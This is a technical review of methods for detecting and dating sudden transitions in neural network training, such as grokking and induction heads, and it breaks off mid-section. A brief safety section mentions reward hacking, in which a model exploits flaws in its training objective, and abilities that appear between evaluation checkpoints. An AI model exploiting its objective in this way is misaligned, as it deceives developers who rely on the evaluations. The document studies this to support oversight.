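# Checking detectors of sudden change in neural network training when the true transition times are unknown

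## What the detectors look for and why the true dates are missing

Neural networks sometimes gain an ability, or reorganise their inner workings, within a short stretch of training. Transition detectors are methods for finding and dating these changes. A detector computes some quantity from copies of the model saved at intervals during training, then uses the resulting series to estimate dates. Nobody knows the true dates for a large language model, so validating a detector requires evidence other than a direct comparison with them.

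A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error, called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seeds are random samples from the same training procedure.

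The loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, which makes sudden changes easy to miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one explanation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research into the inner workings of networks. A model may learn many separate units of capability, each abruptly. Because these units appear at different frequencies in the data, their combined loss can still fall smoothly.

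### Two standard examples

Grokking is the clearest case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, and held back half of the table for testing. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back half barely improved until step 100,000 and caught up only near step 1,000,000. The delay is also sensitive to the amount of training data. On another of their tables, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%.

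In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained such a network, a one-layer transformer, on addition modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and adds the rotations, using only five frequencies. They used these frequencies to define two new measurements. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output and measures how well the general solution already works. Excluded loss removes them and measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

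The measurements split the training run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the data. Over the next 8,000 epochs, up to epoch 9,400, the general algorithm gradually took shape while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped as weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised solution.

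Induction heads are the standard example of sudden change in language models. An attention head is a component that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so after "A B" has appeared once, a second "A" makes "B" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each model gained from a longer context, as the difference between its loss at the 500th token and at the 50th. The gain was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump.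 One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show the gain.

To test whether induction heads and in-context learning are linked, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could host an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The evidence for a link is strong for small models. For large models, it is mostly that the two appear at about the same time, which is weaker evidence because each large model has only about 15 checkpoints. The timing also depends on the training setup. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

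### How loosely people use "phase transition"

In physics a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, has a strict definition in terms of thermodynamic quantities. Machine-learning researchers borrow the phrase for almost any fast change. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, use it interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence". They locate a break in a curve *f* at the point of greatest acceleration:

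$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This formula returns a date for every curve, even one with no abrupt change, so a date is not evidence that a transition took place.

Barez and colleagues deliberately use the phrase broadly, to cover qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations without assuming that the two shift together or that either is discontinuous. This caution is reasonable because, in some controlled settings, many attention heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp overall change comes from adding up their contributions. The word "transition", meaning a rapid and lasting change in a model's behaviour or internals during training, avoids the physical claim.

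The term "emergence" can also cause confusion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition compares finished models of different sizes, while a detector compares checkpoints of one model at different times, so a result about model size does not necessarily apply to training time.

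### The objection that the jump is in the metric

Some abrupt curves owe their shape to the scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the case in 2023 with simple arithmetic. Suppose a task requires *L* tokens and counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently, its accuracy is about $p^L$. For a ten-token answer:

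| Probability per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The steady improvement in the left column appears in the right column as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. A small test set makes this effect stronger, because a model with an accuracy of 0.001 will usually score zero on 100 questions.

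More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps disappeared. These results compare models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to accuracy plotted over checkpoints.

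Some changes still appear under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored their checkpoints. On the multiple-choice examination MMLU and three other hard tests, all three models stayed at chance until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score. However, the Brier score also fell before the threshold, which they discount because a lower score need not mean a better grasp of the task. Performance after the threshold also climbed gradually rather than jumping.

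The evidence for sudden change within single training runs is stronger. Chen and colleagues found that the breaks in their language models persisted under continuous metrics, and also when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. The in-context learning measure used to date the formation of induction heads is a difference between two losses and has no threshold.

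Randomness between runs can also cause abrupt changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reinitialised the final layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture with 10% MMLU data. The copies split into a group near 0% accuracy, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a group at or above 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. The split also appeared in the continuous loss (p < 0.001 on a test for more than one cluster). A curve through one model per size can therefore jump only because neighbouring points come from different groups.

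Other data favour the sceptics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the classic sharp transition. The metric therefore explains many reported jumps but not others, and Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which jumps reflect real changes inside the model. If the reference date used for validation comes from an all-or-nothing score, a good detector of internal change may be wrongly marked as missing an event that never happened inside the network.

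### Why nobody knows the dates

In a toy task, the experimenter knows which ability to wait for and has a test for it. Power and colleagues dated generalisation to the first step at which validation accuracy reached 99%. Someone else might choose a different threshold, but they could apply it to the same validation curve.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, offers much less evidence of when changes happen. A change may have no name, so nobody has written a test for it. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method that groups training examples with similar loss histories. It found concepts that models learned abruptly with no matching event in the overall loss. Barez and colleagues add that a flat loss derivative is not evidence that nothing changed. A change may also unfold over a long period, as the grokking circuit did, or alter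 the model's internals without affecting any score.

Even when a change is known to occur, checkpoint spacing limits how precisely it can be dated. The Pythia models, a public suite for studying training, process about 2.1 million tokens per step, and their developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. If induction heads form in these models over the same 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported, only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside that window. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens, so a transition spanning 2.5 billion tokens could begin and end between two of them.

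Large runs are also too expensive to repeat, and most recipes are run only once. Zhao and colleagues show that when the random seed determines whether a model learns something at all, one cannot tell from a single run whether the result is typical of the recipe or specific to that seed.

### Three dates that can differ

Even a well-understood change can have more than one correct date, because the network's internals, its behaviour and the training recipe can change at different times.

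Chen and colleagues dated internal and behavioural change separately in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of that fall, certain attention heads abruptly began to focus on words grammatically related to the word being processed, a change they call the structure onset. Accuracy on a grammar test began to rise sharply later, at what they call the capabilities onset. When they suppressed the attention pattern throughout training, the later gain in grammar did not occur, so the internal change was a precondition of the behavioural one.

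The training log records when a recipe change happened. For example, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) studies a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, whose training text switched from one web corpus (FineWeb) to another (OWT) at step 17,800. The paper tracks where the widest relative gap falls in a ranked list of singular values, which measure the strength of separate directions in a matrix. The gap was in third position before the switch and in second position after it. The log gives the exact time of the recipe change, but the effect on the model may come later or never. It is also useful to check for recipe changes around a known transition. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that no scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay fell in the induction-head window, so the schedule did not produce the transition.

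Whether an alarm counts as correct can depend on which of these dates the validator uses. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at epoch 5,000 of the grokking run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. The test loss starts to drop 4,400 epochs later, so judged by behaviour the alarm is either a very early warning or a false alarm, depending on how long a lead the validator accepts. Judged by the network's internals, the alarm falls in the middle of circuit formation. The training recipe never changed, so it gives no date to compare with the alarm.

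### Public checkpoints and the substitutes for ground truth

Outsiders can study these questions because some developers publish their checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can link any checkpoint to the exact text the model had seen by then. The suite has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each originally had one training run with 154 checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five of the sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, adding 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. They could not afford to repeat the larger sizes. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss Apertus models also come with intermediate checkpoints and documented training recipes.

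Without true dates, a validator can use three substitutes. Internal consistency is how well a detector's dates agree within one run when it is given different settings, data samples or related signals. Cross-run reproducibility is how well the dates, or their order, agree across separately trained models. Intervention alignment is how much more often alarms fall at documented changes to training than they would by chance.

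### Why a wrong detector matters for safety

Developers test models for dangerous abilities at intervals during training. Barez and colleagues point out that if such an ability can appear after a little more training, a clean result at one checkpoint offers limited assurance about the next. Olsson and colleagues raise the same worry about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training objective. A detector could tell a developer when to stop and test again. However, it gives false reassurance if it misses transitions, and if it raises too many alarms, it uses up testing time until staff stop responding.

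Past work gives little protection against either failure. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a signal from it, and then trace that signal back through the saved checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues knew their network's algorithm in detail, including its five frequencies, but still had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

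## How detectors turn checkpoints into dates

A detector's errors can come from the quantity computed from each checkpoint or from the rule that turns the resulting series into dates. Most transitions are too small to leave a peak in the slope of the training loss, as Barez and colleagues point out, so researchers have looked for quantities that respond to changes in a model's outputs or weights. Four methods recur: comparing outputs before and after a date, estimating the shape of the loss surface, fitting a hidden Markov model, and running a general change-point algorithm.

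### Comparing outputs before and after a date

Physicists have methods for finding transitions in materials without knowing in advance which property will change. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts one of these methods to language models. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow. If the model changes abruptly during training, these probabilities will differ before and after the change, whatever the change is, so the method doesn't need a test for a specific ability.

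The procedure starts with a prompt and a set of evenly spaced checkpoints. For a candidate date halfway between two checkpoints, it averages the output distributions of the *L* checkpoints before the date to get *P*, and those of the *L* checkpoints after it to get *Q*. It then scores how dissimilar *P* and *Q* are, repeats this for every candidate date, and reports the dates where the score has a local maximum.

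Arnold and colleagues mostly use a score that they call the linear dissimilarity. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text *x* and must say which side of the date it came from. The probability that it came from before the date is *P(x)*/(*P(x)* + *Q(x)*). The score takes the probability that the judge gives to the correct side, doubles it, subtracts one, and averages the result over texts from both sides:

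$$D=\tfrac12\sum_x P\,\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q\,\frac{Q-P}{P+Q}=\tfrac12\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no text. Suppose only two answers are possible, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) before the date and (0.1, 0.9) after it. Each answer contributes 0.8²/1 = 0.64, so the measure is half their sum, or 0.64.

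Real models can produce too many texts to sum over, so Arnold and colleagues estimate the score from samples. They generate thousands of short outputs at each point and compute each one's probability under the models on both sides. This requires the models' next-token probabilities but not their weights.

The main setting is *L*. The score depends on the square of the difference, so small steps add little to it. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, the score with *L* = 1 never exceeds 0.02, while with *L* = 4 it reaches 0.16 in the middle of the fall. A small *L* misses gradual changes like this one. It also lets one odd checkpoint create a peak, as happened in some Pythia training curves. A large *L* averages out these outliers, but it makes the date less precise, can merge neighbouring transitions, and cannot date transitions within *L* checkpoints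 of either end of the run.

The method typically errs by returning too many dates, because every noisy curve has local maxima and the rule sets no minimum height for them. It can also miss a change that does not affect the answers to the chosen prompts, because such a change does not alter the score.

### The local learning coefficient

The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the weights. Near a good solution, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others have no effect. Statisticians call the surface degenerate when the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from singular learning theory, measures this degeneracy. A lower LLC means a more degenerate surface and, loosely, a simpler model.

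The LLC is defined exactly as the exponent λ in a volume. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights near a minimum *w\** whose loss is within ε of the loss at *w\** falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss is *w*² in a single weight, the allowed range is |*w*| < √ε, so that weight contributes ½. A weight that enters as *w*⁴ contributes ¼, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. These contributions add, so the LLC of *w*₁² + *w*₂² is 1 and that of *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ is ½. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes neither value, so the LLC does not measure curvature.

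Nobody can measure this volume directly in a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC at each checkpoint with a formula developed by Lau and co-workers:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\right],\qquad p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

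Here ℓₙ is the loss on *n* examples, and the average runs over weights *w* drawn from the distribution *p* around the checkpoint *w\**. A larger β makes weights with a low loss more likely, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. On a degenerate surface the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

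For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, with a step size of 0.001, γ = 100 and *n*β = 21.7. The whole curve took about 200 GPU-hours. Poor settings can ruin the estimate in several ways:

- If the steps are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate explodes.
- If they are too small, the chains do not converge.
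- If γ is too small, a chain can escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which makes the estimate negative. A true LLC is always positive.

Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked a sample of earlier checkpoints.

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Lau and colleagues showed that the estimator recovers the right value at minima they constructed and at the end of ordinary training. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training but consider the reason an open question.

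To get dates, they fit a smooth curve to the estimates, compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time, and mark the points where the slope is zero. A curve can also flatten without turning, and its slope may then come close to zero without reaching it, so they set a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat. They report that the result is sensitive to the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and the choice between time and its logarithm. Using log time instead of time does not move a given curve's turning points, because the slope against log *t* is *t* times the slope against *t*. It does affect which near-flat stretches count as flat, since the same slope against *t* gives a larger slope against log *t* later in training.

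These critical points mark stage boundaries, which are pauses between changes. The rule divides the small language model's training into five stages. A peak in the dissimilarity score instead marks the moment of fastest change. The two methods can therefore both correctly detect a transition but date it differently, so a validator who compares them should expect an offset. The typical error with the LLC curve is a false boundary where noise flattens the curve. Noise was high late in the language model's training, and Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from possible further boundaries there.

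### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats a series of measurements as the output of a system that moves at random between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used such a model to sort checkpoints into states.

They begin by computing 14 summary statistics from each checkpoint, such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights and the spread of the singular values of the weight matrices. They rescale each statistic within each run to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *z*ₜ is the resulting list of numbers at checkpoint *t* and *s*ₜ is the hidden state, the model is

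$$p(z_{1:T},s_{1:T})=p(s_1)\,p(z_1|s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}p(s_t|s_{t-1})\,p(z_t|s_t),\qquad p(z_t|s_t=k)=\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

The standard Baum-Welch algorithm fits the model. It computes how probable each state is at each checkpoint under the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The detector then assigns each checkpoint a state and reports a date wherever the state changes. Hu and colleagues call the diagram of states and the moves between them the training map, and each run takes its own path through it.

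The most important setting is the number of states. Adding states always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so Hu and colleagues hold out 20% of the runs and choose the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty matters because, with 14 statistics and unrestricted covariances, each extra state adds 14 averages and 105 variances and covariances. Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs per task to fit their models, which is feasible for a toy network but not for a large language model.

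Hidden Markov models typically err by cutting a smooth process into pieces. The model describes each state as a fixed average plus noise, so no single state fits a steady drift, and the fitting procedure uses several states to cover it. In Hu and colleagues' own results, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset learned smoothly, yet the model still divided its training into a chain of states, with the size of the weights rising at every step along the chain. The dates between those states mark when a drifting quantity came closer to one state's average than to another's.

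To test whether the states carry information, Hu and colleagues used the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state to predict when the run would reach a set accuracy. A linear regression explained 97.7% of the variation between runs on modular addition and 96.1% on sparse parities, a task in which a network must find the three input bits out of 40 that determine the answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it explained 15.4%, which was not statistically significant. The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a run that learns late necessarily spends more of its checkpoints in the states that precede learning. The regression also uses the whole run, so it does not forecast when a run will learn.

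### Change-point algorithms and the penalty

Change-point algorithms take any series and divide it into segments with different statistics. The usual approach is to choose the boundaries τ₁, …, τ_K that minimise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} C(y_{\tau_k+1:\tau_{k+1}})+\beta K$$

The cost *C* measures how badly a segment fits a simple description. A common choice is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's average. The penalty β (unrelated to the β in the LLC formula) is added to the total for each additional boundary. Without it, the best solution would put every checkpoint in its own segment.

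PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", finds the exact minimum. It works through the series from left to right and computes the best total cost *F(t)* up to each checkpoint *t*, using

$$F(t)=\min_{s<t}\left[F(s)+C(y_{s+1:t})+\beta\right]$$

where *s* is the position of the last boundary before *t*. It discards any *s* that can no longer be the best choice for later checkpoints, which keeps the calculation fast. Binary segmentation is a cruder alternative. It splits the series at the best single point, then splits the pieces, and so on.

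PELT's minimum is exact, but it is only as meaningful as the penalty. Consider two series of ten checkpoints. One is 0 for five checkpoints and then 1 for five. The other rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and contains no sudden change. With the squared-deviation cost, the number of boundaries is as follows:

| Penalty β | Boundaries in the sudden step | Boundaries in the straight line |
|---|---|---|
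| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 3 |

Only the second row gives the right answer for both series. On a real run, the penalty also determines how many transitions the detector reports, but nobody knows the right number. These algorithms also usually measure time in checkpoints instead of training steps. Many developers save checkpoints more often early in training, which spreads early changes over more points and can shift the estimated dates.

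CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the name of two different procedures. The original, from industrial quality control in the 1950s, runs as data arrive. It adds up how far each new value exceeds its normal level, resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The other is applied to a finished series and picks the point where the averages before and after differ most. It returns a date for every series, even one without a transition.

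Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used the backward-looking version on a language model that they trained on 100 million words for 30,800 steps. For each of 67 grammatical categories, they followed the difference in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) between correct and incorrect sentences. They then dated the moment when the two separated, once with CUSUM and once with a software package called ruptures, which offers PELT and binary segmentation. The average dates were:

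| Pattern of learning | Categories | Average CUSUM date | Average ruptures date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference early and throughout | 34 | step 7,351 | step 6,234 |
| Correct preference only late | 9 | step 20,367 | step 6,994 |
| Wrong preference early and throughout | 24 | step 5,542 | step 6,798 |

For the late learners, the two methods differ by more than 13,000 steps on the same model and the same sentences. In the categories where the model ended up preferring the correct sentences, all the ruptures dates fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750, while the CUSUM dates run from step 350 to step 30,000. A likely cause is the CUSUM formula, which compares plain averages without allowing for the extra noise in averages of short segments. In a series of 50 checkpoints with independent noise, the difference between the two averages is about twice as variable when one side holds only three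 checkpoints as when the split is in the middle. Noise therefore pulls estimated dates towards the ends of the run. Manna and colleagues left out a few checkpoints at each end to limit this, but many of their CUSUM dates are still close to the ends.

### Results when the answer is known

A researcher can test a detector on a change whose location is known in advance. Arnold and colleagues did this by varying a number in the prompt instead of training time. They gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", replacing T with different integers. A model that can compare integers should change its answer abruptly at 42. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, the dissimilarity score had a clear peak around 42 and was nearly flat elsewhere. The peak appeared with every version of the score and every value of *L* they tried. The score also peaked there with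 a chat-tuned version of Llama 3.

The untuned models, including all the Pythia models tested, gave flat curves. Arnold and colleagues take this to mean that those models do not order integers. This is plausible, but it relies on the detector being correct, so the flat curves cannot also be evidence that the detector reports no change when nothing changes.

A related experiment used only the integer as the prompt. All the Pythia models produced a peak between 2020 and 2021. Their tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. Arnold and colleagues suggest that this causes the peak, and the Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenisers have no such boundary, do not show it. The detector had found a real change in the model's input and output, but the change was unrelated to ability. In a training run,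 a peak could similarly come from an incidental change in how a model phrases its answers.

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. For the smallest Pythia model, the score peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5, close to the peaks of a separate measure borrowed from thermal physics. The higher-temperature transition also appeared in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores the words around them, so a peak can arise without the structure that lets a language model use context. Arnold and colleagues think "crossover" describes this transition better than "phase transition".

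Hidden Markov models have had a harder test that includes overlapping transitions. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares 53 measures that require no knowledge of the task. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to each measure's trajectory and checked how well it recovered the known phases of training. They used ordinary modular addition and a new multilingual version, in which the share of training data in each language controls how much successive transitions overlap. Recovery was worse for all 53 measures when transitions overlapped.

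It also became worse when the researchers fitted the model directly to validation accuracy, which is about as close to the event as a signal can be. Some of the failure must therefore come from the hidden Markov model, and a better measure would not fix that part. Prediction entropy (how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are), the effective number of dimensions in a principal component analysis, and the LLC were most consistently among the best measures. However, this ranking only shows how well each measure works with this particular dating rule.

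Change-point algorithms did poorly in a test on image models where the true answer was known. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small networks on synthetic images built from three known factors, and so could measure at every checkpoint how accurately a simple readout recovered those factors from the network's internal features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling throughout. The declining runs looked better than the others at every checkpoint after the decline began, by eight of the eleven signals that could be monitored without access to the factors.

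Kakati then ran the online CUSUM and two related methods on every signal, with alarm thresholds set on separate control runs. Even the best combination raised an alarm within ten epochs of the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and it also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. The true figure is probably lower, because this combination was picked from dozens after seeing the results. One signal, LiDAR, caught most declines, but only because Kakati had mistakenly computed it using the known factors. Kakati tested only three standard methods and does not conclude that the declines are undetectable.

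### Spectral diagnostics for grokking

Grokking is the most popular test for detectors because the event is easy to define and toy runs take little compute. Several recent detectors use spectral quantities, which describe how strongly a matrix or a process acts in each of its main directions, and the evidence for these detectors varies widely in strength. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* defines every move of the widest gap between singular values as a phase transition, so under that definition its rule cannot produce a false date. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticises an earlier spectral indicator for being published without a lead time, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with simpler methods. It also reports that its own label-free indicator failed when retested for confirmation.

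Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested two signals on the same runs: the share of the weights' movement along a single main direction, and the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of training updates matters. To compute the defect, Xu updates the model on batch A and then batch B, repeats this from the same starting weights in the reverse order, and measures the distance between the two results relative to the size of the updates. An alarm occurs when the median of five such measurements exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed floor of 20. Xu counts grokking as having occurred when test accuracy is at least 98% in three consecutive evaluations.

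On SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the defect rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. On a task about nested brackets, it did so in all 15. The single-direction signal changed before grokking on the brackets task but after it on SCAN, so testing only one of the tasks would have led to the wrong general conclusion. Xu also fits a law for the lead time on SCAN, 0.149 × *t*^1.18, where *t* is the step at which the model groks. This law cannot hold when *t* is above about 39,000 steps, because it then gives a lead time longer than *t*, and the slowest SCAN run took about 115,000 steps. The lead times come only from runs that grokked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the defect rises in runs that do not.

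Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report lead times together with false alarms. Their detector follows 100 fixed training examples of modular addition. Every two steps, they record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each example, and summarise these 100 numbers by 19 quantiles (the values below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of them lie). Within windows of 500 steps, they join several successive summaries into one long vector and find the linear rule that best predicts each vector from the one before. They keep only the rule's main components, rebuild the window from them, and compute the relative error:

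$$\text{Res}=\left(\frac{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t-\hat\xi_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert\xi_t\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here ξₜ is the actual vector and ξ̂ₜ is the rebuilt one. A high value means the outputs are changing in a way that no simple linear rule describes.

An alarm occurs when this error exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. The event is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%, and an alarm counts as correct only if it comes earlier. Wang and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new seeds, which gave 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

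| Alarm rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The chosen rule raised more false alarms than correct ones. The estimates are also very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead time. On another set of seeds, with 5 grokking runs and 11 others, the same rule raised no alarms.

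Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93, the chance that a random grokking run scores higher than a random non-grokking run. They present the three rules as points on the same curve, but the area under a curve through those points can be at most 0.80. The 0.93 must reflect something other than the ability to raise an alarm in time, so the alarm counts are a better guide for readers who want to use the detector. Scoring runs by the highest error each one reached gave an AUROC of only 0.41 on a pool of 22 runs. Scoring them by the size of their weights gave 0.98 on the same pool, although this method raised no alarms in a test of timing.

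Wang and colleagues stopped training at 6,000 steps, but some networks trained without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000. Some false alarms may therefore have come from runs classed as non-grokking that would eventually have grokked, although a warning that early would have little practical use.

### Why these results do not carry over to a language-model run

One obstacle is that public checkpoints are sparse. Wang and colleagues recorded their network's outputs every two steps, so a single 500-step window contains 250 records. A Pythia training run has only 154 public checkpoints in total. Their detector could run on such data only with far wider windows, and no one has measured its error rates with windows that wide.

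The thresholds also depend on the size of the model. With the same weight decay, the peak error in Wang and colleagues' experiments averaged 0.24 in a small network, 0.63 in the standard one and 0.84 in a larger one. The largest of these networks has three layers. The alarm rule compares the error with a baseline from the same run, and Xu's baseline comes from the run's first three measurements. The start of pretraining is an especially unsuitable time to set a baseline because a language model's outputs change fastest then, as seen in the dissimilarity score on Pythia.

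Many of the successful signals also depend on knowing the right answer. Wang and colleagues' detector uses the probability of the correct sum. When they replaced this with the raw output scores, every alarm came after grokking, and when they used the network's internal activations, there were no alarms. They attribute both results to their implementation, which suits single numbers better than long lists of them. Still, a developer watching for an unnamed ability has no list of correct answers, which is closer to the situation Kakati simulated by withholding the factors.

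Transitions in language models also probably overlap. If a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, several will often be changing between one checkpoint and the next. Recovery fell for all 53 measures when transitions overlapped in this way, which happened even with only a few languages and a single arithmetic task.

Arnold and colleagues' tests at 42 and 2021 avoid some of these problems because they use real language models, but they vary the prompt given to a finished model. The experimenter can then sample as many integers as needed while everything else stays fixed. Between two training checkpoints, all the weights change at once, and the learning rate may change as well. A peak at 42 is good evidence that the score responds to an abrupt change in outputs, but it does not show how often the score would also peak in a run where the outputs change only gradually.

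## Fixing what counts as an event before looking

Before testing a detector, a validator has to choose a criterion for the event, a time axis, the data on which to look for a change, and how far an alarm can be from the event and still count as a match. Any of these choices can make a failed detector look successful, so the validator should write them down before seeing any alarms.

### One learning curve, several dates

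Suppose a model's accuracy on a task follows a smooth S-curve, $1/(1+e^{-(t-3000)/500})$, where *t* is the training step. The curve has no noise, and nobody disputes that the model learned the task. The date still depends on the rule:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Point where a three-piece line fitted to the curve starts to climb | about step 1,700 |
| Greatest acceleration | about step 2,350 |
| Steepest slope, or first reaching 50% | step 3,000 |
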